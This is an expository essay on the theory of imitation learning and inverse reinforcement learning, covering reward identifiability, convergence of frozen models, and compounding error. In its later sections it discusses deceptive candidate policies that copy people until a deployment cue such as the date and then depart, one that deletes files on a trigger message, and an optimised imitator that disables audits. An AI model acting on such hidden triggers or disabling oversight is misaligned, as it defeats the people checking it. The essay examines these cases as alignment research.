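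Choi and Kim search for the MAP reward function by starting from some reward function, computing its best policy, and adjusting the rewards in the direction that raises the posterior probability fastest. The search may stop at a local maximum. Because the same policy can be best for a whole region of reward functions, the algorithm stores each region's boundaries and skips the planning when it re-enters one. In simulated grids of 576 and 1,024 squares, with the correct prior, it lost less value than PolicyWalk in all four comparisons where both produced a result (0.16 against 2.21 in the smallest problem). With a uniform prior, it lost less value in three out of four. Choi and Kim also show that several earlier IRL methods amount to MAP estimation with particular priors and measures of fit.

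### What a complete record leaves open

A gap in the log made it impossible to tell the clerk's two goals apart. Some ambiguity remains even if the observer knows the person's whole policy. If every situation has the same reward, every policy is optimal, so an observer who assumes the person plans perfectly can explain any behaviour by saying that the person doesn't care what happens.

Noise in a person's actions helps an observer infer their goals, since the frequency of each mistake shows how much was at stake. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, note that if the person is noisily rational and the observer models their planning correctly, any reward function that reproduces the person's policy also ranks all other policies in the right order. The remaining ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays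 the same, but if it changes, reward functions that used to agree may rank policies differently. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that recordings from several environments can guarantee transfer without fully identifying the reward, if actions have sufficiently different effects across those environments.

Recorded actions are also ambiguous because they depend on beliefs as well as goals. A clerk who approves an unaudited payment may not mind fraud, or may wrongly believe that somebody else has checked it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) treats this problem for AI agents whose behaviour only partly reveals their model of the world. It examines which actions remain possible in a new situation, given all the world models that fit the observed behaviour.

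### When the planner is unknown too

So far the observer has known the planner. Real people forget things, procrastinate and overrate their chances, and nobody has a full description of how. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can learn about the goal and the planner together. They assume that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, so further observation can't help. The observer must then split the policy into a planner and a reward function that together produce it.

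Any reward function will do, because there is always a planner that ignores its input and outputs the recorded policy. The usual remedy in such cases is to prefer simple explanations, and Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair. The trouble is that several absurd pairs are very simple:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the clerk |
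|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | Wants to do exactly what the clerk does |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what the policy does, 0 otherwise | Hates every one of these actions, and always picks the worst |

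A program for the policy can be extended to output any of these absurd pairs of planner and reward with a few more lines. No pair that produces the policy can be much shorter than the policy's shortest program, because adding a short instruction to run the planner on the reward turns the pair into a program for the policy. The absurd pairs are therefore always among the simplest that produce it.

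The same trick works on a sensible pair of goal and planner. If both are reversed, the clerk wants fraud to succeed but is as bad at helping it as the original clerk was good at preventing it. The behaviour is identical and the program is barely longer. Acting on the wrong pair could have serious consequences. Whatever policy a machine adopts on the person's behalf, its regret (the value it forgoes by not acting optimally) is at least half the largest possible under some reward function that the observer cannot rule out.

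Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that any sensible pair is considerably more complex than the absurd ones. A sensible pair has to contain precise facts about bias, such as how much an irrelevant number shifts the price a person will pay for wine, and how much it does so for chocolate. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures, and even one person's judgements can vary from one conversation to the next.

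This conjecture seems to me the weakest part of the argument.

Human behaviour is very complicated, so a sensible pair can be very complicated too and still be the simplest way to generate it. If people act by applying a flawed planner to a set of wants, the shortest program for their policy might do the same, and the absurd pairs, which contain that policy, would be slightly longer. Nobody has shown whether brains work this way. Even if they do, the pair with the reversed goal is only a few bits longer than the original. Under a prior that halves the weight for each extra bit, a reversed pair that is two bits longer has a quarter of the original's weight, and no amount of behavioural data reduces that ratio.

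Another reply is that people tell us what they want. Someone who says "I'd be exercising if I were more rational" seems to be reporting both a goal and a flaw in the planner. But speech is also behaviour, so the absurd pairs reproduce it too. To treat the remark as evidence of either, the observer has to assume that people are reasonably honest and know something about themselves. Mindermann and Armstrong call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot supply them. They think people must share some of these assumptions, since we often agree about what others want, and they hope that a few would be enough to infer goals.

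A direct imitator avoids this problem because all these pairs produce the same policy, so a developer who only wants to predict the clerk doesn't need to choose among them. *Preferences as an instinctive stance* similarly argues that we assign preferences to people in order to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

### How accurate the planner model has to be

In practice, developers assume a model of how the person plans and hope that it is close enough. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) describes a person who sees only a few steps ahead and walks to a nearby reward, unaware of a larger one further off. An observer who assumes the person plans far ahead concludes that the nearby reward must be worth nearly as much as the distant one. In the paper's simulations, errors in the inferred goals were far larger when the observer used the wrong planning model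 than when the observer had the right model of an irrational person.

How the damage grows with the error is a matter of dispute. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first prove a discouraging result: for any log with continuous actions, there is a possible human whose behaviour differs only slightly from the assumed model, but for whom the inferred reward is badly wrong. This human is contrived, with odd habits at exactly the recorded actions. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, they prove a much better one:

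expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average KL divergence between the real and the assumed human

KL divergence is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when another is true, averaged here over the situations the person actually visits. Halving the divergence halves the bound, and the constant c is larger when the data make it easier to tell parameters apart.

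Hong and colleagues then tested this on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. Ten people played, and mostly failed to allow for gravity. The researchers trained a behaviour-cloned policy on the recordings as a model of the human, and mixed it in increasing proportions into a near-optimal planner. The closer the assumed planner was to the cloned policy, the smaller the error in the inferred goal. This result is encouraging, but the goal was a single number, the horizontal position of the pad. The result is also a little circular as an argument for inverse reinforcement learning, since the accurate model of the human came from direct imitation.

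Skalse and Abate reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward, which is rarely available, and measure error by the distance between parameters, which can be tiny even when two goals are opposites. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank policies. By this measure, a wrong β does no harm because it only rescales the rewards, but even a small error in the discount rate can be disastrous.

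For example, suppose we add to a reward function a bonus of 910 points for entering a certain room and a penalty of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount rate of 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 points at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the person's behaviour does not change. An observer who assumes 0.91 therefore cannot tell whether the bonus and penalty are part of the goal. If the person's real rate is 0.90, the penalty is worth only 900 points, and each visit brings a net gain of 10. Multiplying the bonus and penalty by a thousand makes the gain 10,000, but the observer still sees no difference. A small mistake about how the world responds to actions causes a similar problem.

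Small errors in the policy can be just as bad. Suppose someone prefers one option to another by only 0.01 points. With β at 1, they choose it 50.25% of the time, while someone with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75% of the time. An imitator can confuse these two people with almost no error in its policy, but an observer who confuses them when inferring their goals gets those goals backwards. Skalse and Abate prove that under any planner model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward, arbitrarily similar policies can come from nearly opposite goals.

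These are worst cases over every possible reward function. Skalse and Abate grant that restricting the set of candidates might avoid some of them, provided the set still includes the true reward. That may be why a search for one landing pad went well. This is less reassuring for the household, because nobody knows how to reduce its goals to a few numbers.

A good fit also doesn't show that the planner model is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) first fits a policy to the log, then solves for a reward that explains that policy under a standard noisy planner. Such a reward exists for any policy that gives every action some probability, so the method always returns one, whether or not the person has that goal. Goals are also harder to infer when people are still learning their job. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026)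 points out that earlier work on uncertain or suboptimal humans assumed a fixed policy, and develops a method for demonstrators who improve over time.

### Predicting with a goal and optimising it

Whether a wrong goal matters depends on what it is used for. Skalse and Abate (2024) write in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that when the purpose is imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the real ones, as long as they help the imitation. A developer can feed the inferred goal back into the noisy planner to predict behavior. In familiar situations, mistakes in the goal and in the planner tend to offset each other because the developer fitted the two together. In unfamiliar situations, the prediction can be more accurate than direct imitation if the goal and the planner are both right. For example, a clone of the audited clerk has no data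 on unaudited payments, but the blame goal, if true, correctly predicts that the clerk will hold only 27% of the suspicious ones.

Replacing the noisy planner with one that makes fewer mistakes can make the system behave worse. If the inferred goal is to avoid blame, the improved system lets every unaudited suspicious payment through. It also has a reason to disable the audits, which no clerk in the log ever did. If the inferred goal is to prevent fraud, the system could block every supplier, so that it never paid a fraudulent invoice and never had to spend effort holding one. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that some environments amplify small disagreements between the learned and the true reward, so they cannot bound how badly the system will perform without knowing where it will run.

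This removes the main safety argument for imitation, because an action no human would take can get the highest score under an optimised goal.

### Learning what counts as a correct answer

Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, propose an approach between copying a person and inferring a full reward function. A mathematics problem may have millions of correct solutions that differ in method, wording or spacing. A student who wants full marks needs to write only one of them, and doesn't need to match how often teachers write each one. Joshi and colleagues therefore assume that the rule determining which answers are correct belongs to a small set of candidates, and that every demonstrated answer is correct under the true rule. This replaces the assumption that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small set of candidates.

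Maximum likelihood can fail in this setting. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer 0, another accepts both 0 and 1, and the first rule is correct. Every demonstrated answer is then 0, which fits both rules. If the candidate policies include every way of choosing among accepted answers, the maximum-likelihood policy copies the demonstrations on questions it has seen but may answer 1 on all the others. A real network would probably learn to answer 0 on new questions too, so the example shows a gap in the guarantee more than a likely failure.

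Their own algorithm starts by giving every rule a weight of 1. For each question in turn, it outputs the answer with the most total weight from the rules that accept it. It then receives a demonstrated answer, but no feedback on whether its own answer was correct. A rule's weight drops to zero if it rejects the demonstrated answer, and doubles if it accepts the demonstrated answer but rejects the algorithm's.

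The doubling limits the number of mistakes. The algorithm's answer had at least as much weight as the demonstrated one, so the weight that doubles is never more than the weight that disappears, and the total cannot grow. The true rule's weight never drops to zero and doubles with each mistake, so after *m* mistakes it is at least 2ᵐ. It cannot exceed the starting total, which is the number of rules. With a thousand candidate rules, the algorithm therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it answers. Joshi and colleagues use this to derive a guarantee for learning from a fixed log, in which the number of demonstrations needed grows with the logarithm of the number of rules. If the demonstrator sometimes errs, a variant can still match the demonstrator's error rate to within a factor of 1.5.

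The method avoids Mindermann and Armstrong's problem by assuming that demonstrators are always correct, so there is no irrationality to separate from their goals. This assumption is reasonable for a curated set of solved problems, but not for records of people using a computer at home. The guarantee also covers only what the rules describe. If the rules check only that the clerk's total matches the invoice, a program that alters the invoice to match its total counts as correct.

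## Proofs about when a frozen estimate can be trusted

Cohen's view that a frozen model is safe after enough recording relies on a theorem he mentioned in 2019 while defending the proposal. It applies when the true policy has a positive prior weight. For any margin of error, if T, the number of recorded cycles, is large enough, the MAP estimate gives every event a probability within that margin of the true one. This includes events far in the future, such as the household leaking a client's file within the next thirty years.

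The relevant measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the distance between two distributions over the whole future is 0.01, their probabilities for any event differ by at most one percentage point.

### Why the estimate converges

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the original result in 1962. They considered two forecasters who see the same data. One knows the true distribution, and the other never gives zero probability to any event whose true probability is positive. With probability 1, the total variation distance between their forecasts shrinks to zero as the data accumulate. A Bayes mixture meets this condition because the true policy is one of the policies it averages, so it gives every event at least *w* times its true probability.

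The MAP estimate is harder to analyse because it can switch to a different candidate after any action. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (Hutter, 2009) proves that it converges in the same sense. (MDL, or minimum description length, amounts to MAP estimation when the prior sets the code lengths.) The theorem assumes that the candidates can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and that the true policy is one of them. It allows the people to learn or change their habits, and it doesn't require any situation to occur twice.

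The proof compares each rival with the true policy by dividing the probability that the rival gives to the log by the probability that the true policy gives to it. Each new action multiplies this ratio by a factor that averages at most 1 when the true policy is acting. A positive quantity that never drifts upwards on average settles down eventually, with probability 1. There are two cases:

- The ratio goes to zero. The evidence against the rival then grows without limit, and the MAP estimate stops choosing it, however large its prior weight was.
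- The ratio settles at a positive number. New actions then hardly change it, because the rival and the true policy give almost the same probabilities to whatever is likely to come next. Choosing this rival does no harm.

If the list of candidates is finite, only harmless rivals are left after some point. If it is infinite, the MAP estimate might keep switching to ever more complicated rivals that the data have not yet ruled out. Hutter deals with this by treating all the rivals beyond some point on the list as one averaged rival. If their prior weights add up to δ, the probability that the MAP estimate keeps returning to them forever is at most δ ÷ *w*. Choosing a point further down the list makes δ as small as we like.

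These results don't guarantee that the MAP estimate finds the true policy. Hutter describes two models of a coin, one with a fixed bias and one whose bias varies around that value by less and less. The MAP estimate can switch between the two forever. This is harmless because their predictions become practically identical, but developers can't count on the estimate to stop changing, or on the posterior to concentrate on one policy, as a signal to freeze.

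### From predicting to acting

Hutter applies the theorem to a company that trains a predictor in-house, then sells it and lets it run without further learning. A short argument extends the theorem to imitators, which also act and so affect what they see next.

Combine each candidate policy with the real environment to get a distribution over complete logs, including the observations. The environment's factors cancel, as they did in Bayes' rule, so the combination with the highest posterior weight is the one that contains the MAP policy. Applied to these distributions, the theorem gives

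largest difference, over all future events, between P(event | log, frozen model acts from now on) and P(event | log, household acts from now on) → 0 as T → ∞

Both probabilities already include the consequences of the actions, so if the model's mistakes led it into strange situations where it behaved badly, the difference would reflect that. When the difference is 0.01, one can pair the two futures so that they are identical from start to finish with 99% probability.

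The argument holds only if the model continues from the end of the log and the environment reacts to it exactly as it would to the household. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, questioned this kind of assumption in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a forum post announcing Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's paper. She noted that a user taking an action and an AI taking the same action are physically different events. A client who learns that a program wrote an email may well answer it differently.

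The guarantee is also weak for rare disasters because it limits the difference between two probabilities, not their ratio. If the limit is 0.01, a disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance with the household in charge could have a 1% chance with the model in charge. To keep the model's risk near one in a million, the guarantee has to limit the difference to about one in a million.

The theorem about freezing only describes what happens as T grows without limit. Cohen and colleagues instead bound the risk, from the first action onward, of an imitator that starts out knowing nothing and can keep asking for help. Their description of their own results as "unthinkable in the train-then-deploy paradigm" therefore need not conflict with the results above.

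### How quickly the errors run out

Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, studied how fast the two methods learn if they never stop learning. They summed the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over all time. This total is at most ln(1/*w*) for the mixture, a result that goes back to Ray Solomonoff, and at most 21/*w* for the MAP estimate.

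| Prior weight of the true policy | Limit for the mixture | Limit for the MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 21,000 |
| 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 69 | about 2.7 × 10³¹ |
| 2 to the power of minus a trillion | about 700 billion | a number with about 300 billion digits |

The last row gives the weight of a trillion-bit program under the length prior. Paul Christiano used that length as an example in the same forum discussion. He agreed that developers would first have to train on other relevant facts to raise the true policy's weight to an acceptable level.

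The mixture's limit holds because the mixture gives the interaction log at least *w* times the probability that the true policy gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the mixture's total log loss is at most ln(1/*w*) more than the true policy's. The squared error in each cycle is at most the expected extra log loss, so the same limit applies to the total squared error.

For the MAP estimate, the reason is easiest to see if people and candidates are deterministic, meaning they always do the same thing after the same history. Each mistake then permanently eliminates the candidate that made it. A candidate can be the MAP estimate ahead of the true policy only if its prior weight is at least *w*. Prior weights add up to 1, so at most 1/*w* candidates have that much weight, including the true policy. The true policy is never eliminated, so the estimate makes fewer than 1/*w* mistakes. If the mixture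 instead predicts by weighted majority, each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight.

Christiano described a case in which the slow limit applies. In a simplified version, there are 1,000 equally weighted deterministic hypotheses about a household, and 999 of them are false. Each false hypothesis predicts the household correctly on every day but one, and no two fail on the same day.

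On day 1, the mixture gives the correct action a probability of 999/1,000. On day 2 it gives 998/999, and so on until day 999, when two hypotheses are left and the probability is 1/2. These probabilities multiply to 1/1,000, so the total log loss is ln 1,000, or about 6.9. The MAP estimate starts with a thousand-way tie. If each day it happens to pick the hypothesis that is about to fail, it is wrong on all of the first 999 days.

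Suppose the developers freeze the MAP estimate after day 500. The true hypothesis and 499 false ones fit the log equally well, so a random choice among them has a 1 in 500 chance of being correct. Otherwise, the frozen model will make exactly one mistake. When it does, the total variation distance is 1, the largest possible, because the model is certain to do something that the household is certain not to do. Even one mistake could matter, because Christiano's example was about decisions that could be catastrophic.

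Keeping the mixture doesn't necessarily help. If the program draws one hypothesis from the frozen mixture and sticks to it, the chance of getting the true one is still 1 in 500. If it draws a new hypothesis for every action, it makes about one mistake on average over the remaining days. If it always takes the action with the most weight, it avoids mistakes, since only one hypothesis in 500 is wrong on any given day. But under that rule, an imitation of a clerk who approves 80% of requests would approve all of them. The rule also fails in Christiano's original version, where all the false hypotheses choose the same catastrophic action on one unknown day.

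Poland and Hutter give a similar example in which the true sequence is all ones and each rival switches permanently to zeros at a different time. A model frozen on one of those rivals would be wrong forever after the switch.

### Whether the slow case is realistic

Cohen accepted the mathematics but called the situation "pretty preposterous" in the real world. If the first prediction were of a paragraph of ordinary writing, he would expect at least half of the candidates with more prior weight than the truth to predict it wrongly. If each cycle eliminates half of them, a thousand candidates are eliminated after about ten cycles and 2¹⁰⁰ after about a hundred. The MAP estimate would then learn roughly as fast as the mixture. Cohen was not convinced that this fast phase ever ends.

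Christiano answered that a competent but wrong candidate would make mistakes with a probability below 1/T, where T is the feasible length of training. He also thought that if safety depends on most rival candidates failing early, that assumption should be formally stated and analysed, because it doesn't follow from the theorem.

Poland and Hutter consider the error in their all-ones example critical because it stays large for about 1/*w* cycles. In another example, the true policy is a fair coin and the rivals are coins with biases closer and closer to fair. The total error is again proportional to 1/*w*, but after *n* tosses the error per toss is only about 1/*n*, which they consider tolerable in practice. They cite proofs that the tolerable pattern always occurs when the data are independent repetitions of the same process and the prior gives little weight to complicated candidates. A household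 that learns and remembers doesn't produce independent repetitions. They left open whether similar results hold more generally, though the all-ones example shows that some extra assumption is necessary.

The choice of prior also matters. In the 1,000-hypothesis example, every hypothesis has the same weight. Under a length prior, however, a program that copies the household except on day 700 has to include the exception, so it would normally be longer than the true program. Since it fits the data no better, it would never become the MAP estimate, which supports Cohen.

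The main concern is incorrect programs that are shorter than the true one, such as those that leave out what people do in rare situations. Like the program that omitted the clerk's once-a-year refusal, they can outrank the true program for years, because the situations that would reveal their errors don't come up early. Most other incorrect programs would be ruled out within days, as Cohen expects, and then the estimate might improve very little for years. Rapid early improvement is therefore poor evidence that this slow phase won't come.

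Christiano and Cohen also disagreed about the length of rival programs that imitate people well in order to betray them later. Christiano would not have been surprised if such a program were 100 bits shorter than the intended one. That is one part in ten billion of a trillion-bit program, but it leaves room for about 2¹⁰⁰ rivals that are all simpler than the intended program. Cohen guessed that the intended program would be shorter, because a rival has to compute both what the household would do and when to depart from it, but neither he nor Christiano had a proof.

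### What "sufficiently large" means

Developers can't determine when to stop recording from the prior weight alone, even if it is large. Hutter gives an example with two hypotheses. One predicts ones forever, while the other, which is true, predicts *n* ones and then zeros forever. The first *n* cycles are the same under both, and *n* can be arbitrarily large, so no formula based on *w* alone can give a sufficient T for either the mixture or the MAP estimate. Similarly, a clerk who plans to start stealing on the day of a promotion produces the same log before that day as a clerk with no such plan.

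"For sufficiently large T" therefore means only that some sufficient T exists. How large T must be depends on the true policy and the environment, neither of which the developers know.

They can get an actual number if they limit how long the model runs. Suppose again that everything is deterministic, and that the model will take H actions before it is retired. A rival can be the MAP estimate at no more than H freezing points from which it would make a mistake within H actions, because the log soon exposes the mistake if the recording continues. If developers choose the freezing point at random from N cycles, then

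chance of a mistake within H actions ≤ H × (number of rivals ranked above the truth) ÷ N

With 999 rivals and 100 actions, limiting the risk to 1% requires choosing from about 10 million cycles. Using a weighted majority instead of the MAP estimate reduces this to about 100,000. But both numbers are based on the assumption that people never vary, and developers would need to know how many rivals outrank a policy they can't identify. Poland and Hutter consider 1/*w* too large to be relevant in practice when there are many candidates.

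### When the true policy is not a candidate

All these results assume realizability, and more data does not compensate when that assumption fails. None of the candidates in the earlier example matches the clerk's 80% approval rate, so the MAP estimate settles on the 70% candidate. Whatever the value of T, a model frozen at that point refuses 30% of requests, while the clerk refuses 20%.

That error is mild, but Poland and Hutter, citing 2004 work by Peter Grünwald and John Langford, warn that MDL "can fail dramatically" without realizability, that is, when the truth is not among the candidates. Hutter says the common claim that MDL works even then is exaggerated. MDL can still predict well if some candidate is close enough to the truth.

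One way to make realizability plausible is to include every program as a candidate. The assumption then requires only that some program could reproduce people's behavior, including its probabilities. But nobody can search all programs, so any method that developers can run must use a smaller set or an approximation. A neural network of fixed size has a finite number of possible settings, and there is no particular reason to think that one of them exactly matches the household's policy.

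### Situations the household never met

The theorem also weights each future situation by its probability of arising if the household had carried on. Suppose the frozen model's total variation distance from the household is one in a million. If the developers use the model only in a situation that had a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising, the distance there can be a thousand times larger, or one in a thousand. For a situation that could never have arisen, the theorem sets no limit.

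A message telling the model that it is one of seven billion copies might be such a situation. A candidate policy could match the household everywhere else but start deleting files when it reads this message. It would assign the same probability as the true policy to every log the household could have produced, so no amount of recording would reduce its weight relative to the true policy.

Hutter proves a version of the theorem for any fixed sequence of inputs. But the T it requires depends on the whole sequence, including inputs that arrive after the freeze, so this version doesn't protect against someone who studies the frozen model and then chooses what to send it. Poland and Hutter's limit of 21/*w* also holds for any sequence of inputs, but only if the estimate is updated with the right answer after each input.

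This helps with a dispute between Kosoy and the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger in the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Hubinger argued that realizability hardly helps a MAP estimate, because MAP would select a deceptive candidate over the truth if the candidate had more prior weight and the two were indistinguishable on the training data. Kosoy was considering a model trained on artificial environments drawn from the same distribution as the real one, so that its inputs would not reveal when it had been deployed.

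If the environment stays the same, a rival that remains indistinguishable from the truth forever is harmless, because it also behaves like the truth after deployment. But a rival that behaves differently only after a cue can pass every test until the cue appears. Hubinger's examples of cues included the current year and whether anyone had yet factored a certain very large number. He expected any competitive system to have access to internet text, and therefore to such information.

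## Proofs about how small errors grow as the model acts

A cloned policy that makes few errors on recorded situations can still do badly in use, because its own actions lead to situations that the log lacks. Suppose a clerk enters payments in a ledger and always corrects a wrong total before moving on. The log then has almost no pages that begin with a wrong balance. If the model mistypes a total and carries on, its next page begins with a wrong balance. It is more likely to make a second error there, which takes it further from anything in the log. Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a difference between the inputs in training and those in use. Imitation researchers call the resulting growth in errors compounding error.

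Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, blame this mechanism for driving failures in which a car keeps braking because it has just braked. De Haan and colleagues attribute these failures to causal confusion. Spencer and colleagues point out that nothing in these tasks is hidden from the model, so it would learn when to release the brake if it had unlimited data covering every situation. They think it fails because data are limited or because no candidate policy matches the driver exactly.

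### The cost of one error in a thousand

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that the damage from a model's errors can grow with the square of the task's length. The task is an episode of H actions, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. The error rate ε is the probability that the model picks a different action from the demonstrator, averaged over the situations that the demonstrator's actions lead to.

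If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, one can derive the bound by running the two side by side:

1. Until they first disagree, both are in the same situation. The chance that they first disagree at step t is therefore at most εₜ, the model's error rate at that step of the demonstrator's path.
2. After they disagree, the log offers no protection, and the model may lose a full point on every remaining action.
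3. Adding this up over all the steps gives the bound.

extra cost ≤ ε₁ × H + ε₂ × (H − 1) + … + ε_H × 1 ≤ H × (ε₁ + … + ε_H) = H²ε

With ε = 0.001 and H = 100, the limit is 10. If a wrong action had no effect on later situations, the expected number of errors would be only Hε, or 0.1. The same average error rate can produce either result:

| Error rate on the demonstrator's path | After the first wrong action | Expected wrong actions in 100 |
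|---|---|---|
| 0.001 at every step | The model is back in familiar situations | 0.1 |
| 0.001 at every step | Every later action is wrong too | 4.9 |
| 0.1 at the first step, then zero | Every later action is wrong too | 10 |

Ross and Bagnell gave an example that reaches the limit, so no tighter limit can be proved from ε and H alone. In all three rows, the model has about a 90% chance of finishing the episode without a mistake, so the large differences between rows come from what happens after the first mistake.

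### Letting the model act while a person corrects it

If the trouble is that the log lacks the situations the model gets into, developers can collect those situations. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, do this with an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. Record the demonstrator and train a first policy on the recordings.
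2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into. The demonstrator may take some of the actions in early rounds, when the policy is still poor.
3. Have the demonstrator label each situation with the action they would have taken.
4. Add these labels to all the earlier data and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat, and keep the policy that performs best in validation.

The final policy can be frozen, but the household has to stay until the last round is over. Labelling is also difficult because a person must say how they would steer at each moment of a drive while the car does something else.

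The better bound comes from comparing policies that let the model take the first t actions and then hand over to the demonstrator. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the model picks a wrong action at that step. The change is then at most u, the largest extra cost of a single wrong action when the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. Going from the demonstrator to the model takes H such moves, so

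extra cost ≤ u × H × ε′

where ε′ is the model's error rate in the situations it gets itself into. With u = 1 and ε′ = 0.001, the limit is 0.1 instead of 10.

This comparison somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε and ε′ are different numbers. An error rate of 0.001 is easier to achieve on tidy ledgers than on ledgers that a half-trained model has muddled. DAgger's theorem guarantees that, after enough rounds, one of its policies has an error close to that of the best single candidate on all the situations collected. The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to uH. If no candidate handles both tidy and muddled ledgers well, that error may be large.

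The theorem also assumes a strongly convex loss, which roughly means that the loss is bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point. Li and Zhang (2022), in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, give an example where developers count errors instead and the true policy is not a candidate. Every candidate has a loss of at least (H − 1)/H in the situations its own actions lead to, which is 0.99 for H = 100, although some candidate has an average loss of at most 0.5 on the whole collection. To avoid this problem, they draw a candidate separately for each action, which is the kind of mixing that Wei Dai criticised for giving inconsistent answers.

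For the bound to help, u must also be small, which it is if the demonstrator can recover from a wrong action within a few steps. If they can't, u can be as large as H, and the bound becomes H²ε′, no better than before.

When nobody is available to label situations, how well cloning works depends on how many of the situations the model reaches are already in the log. Spencer and colleagues consider a middle case, where the model reaches no situation more than C times as often as the demonstrator does. Cloning then does worse than the demonstrator by at most C × u × Hε or H²ε, whichever is smaller. In the running example, with C = 5 and u = 1, this limit is 0.5. C stays low when demonstrators sometimes slip and then recover, but it may be infinite when a flawless demonstrator leaves no record of how to recover. With an accurate simulator, developers can find out which situations the model reaches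 and reweight the recordings to match, which removes the factor C. Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle case is common in practice, but they found that plain cloning did very well on the standard test tasks, so those tasks were too easy to reveal much about compounding error.

### Log loss and the length of the task

Ross and Bagnell take ε as given, regardless of how the developers obtained it. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* analyses the results of minimising the log loss and reaches a more optimistic conclusion.

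Its proof works with whole episodes. Let p be the probability that the model and a deterministic demonstrator disagree anywhere in an episode. Since they are in the same situation until they first disagree, p is the same whichever of them is acting. The demonstrator's recordings are therefore enough to estimate it. If R is the most reward at stake in an episode, the model loses at most R × p. The older argument limits p by adding up the error rates at each step, which gives Hε. Minimising the log loss fits the probabilities of complete episodes, so it limits p directly. With a confidence of 1 − δ,

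expected loss ≤ 8R × ln(2K ÷ δ) ÷ n

where K is the number of candidates and n the number of recorded episodes. H does not appear. With 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, 10,000 recorded episodes limit the loss to less than 1% of R, whether an episode lasts a hundred actions or a million. If every action can earn a point, R equals H, and the loss can grow in proportion to H but no longer to its square. In the paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the loss did not increase with the length of the task.

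The theorem assumes realizability, and its bound does not depend on H only if the policy uses the same parameters at every step. With separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate policies grows exponentially with H, which adds a factor of H to the bound. Under the theorem's assumptions, consulting the demonstrator during training gives no general advantage, so DAgger's benefits must have another source.

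The bound also depends on whether the demonstrator is deterministic. If the demonstrator's choices vary, as people's do, the main part of the bound shrinks as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. When every action can earn a point, the number of episodes needed can again grow as H². The main part is small if the person varies only between actions that are about equally good, such as two ways of wording a reply.

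Realizability is the hardest of these assumptions to accept for a household. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that without it, the error of a model trained to predict one action at a time can exceed the best candidate's error by a factor proportional to H. According to the paper, a practical algorithm is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case.

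Experiments in *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) point to the same conclusion. In tasks where the model observes only part of the situation, the error of cloned policies grew strongly with H, while DAgger's grew less. Earlier experiments on similar tasks, with the true policy among the candidates, had found little growth. *To Distill or Decide?* therefore suggests that the true policy's absence from the candidates may be a more fundamental cause of error growth than a shortage of data. This evidence is only suggestive because it compares separate sets of experiments.

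### Actions that can never match exactly

A model can press exactly the key a person would have pressed, because a keyboard has a finite number of keys, but it will practically never turn a steering wheel by exactly the same angle as a person. Even if it is always within a hundredth of a degree, its error rate ε is 1. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) concludes that neither the H²ε bound nor the log-loss result is useful for continuous actions like steering, because both require the model to have a real chance of an exact match.

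Developers can instead measure the distance between the model's action and the demonstrator's. The effect of small distances depends on how the system responds. Suppose each action adds a deviation of 0.001. If existing deviations shrink by 10% per step, the total never exceeds 0.01. If they grow by 5% per step, the total is about 2.6 after a hundred steps.

A system is stable if the effects of a disturbance die away. Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which the environment is stable both on its own and with the demonstrator in control. Any simple imitator can still make much larger errors in use than on the recordings. The ratio between the two errors grows at least as fast as 1.05^H, up to constant factors and a ceiling, where H is the number of steps. 1.05^H is about 130 for H = 100 and about 17,000 for H = 200.

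The proof uses two possible environments, each with its own demonstrator. Each demonstrator keeps their own environment stable but would destabilise the other environment, and the recordings are too few to determine which environment is real. Doing nothing would be safe in both environments, but it would be a poor copy of either demonstrator. Any good copy would destabilise one of the environments. In a simulation of such a task, doing nothing or acting at random eventually worked better than every learned policy.

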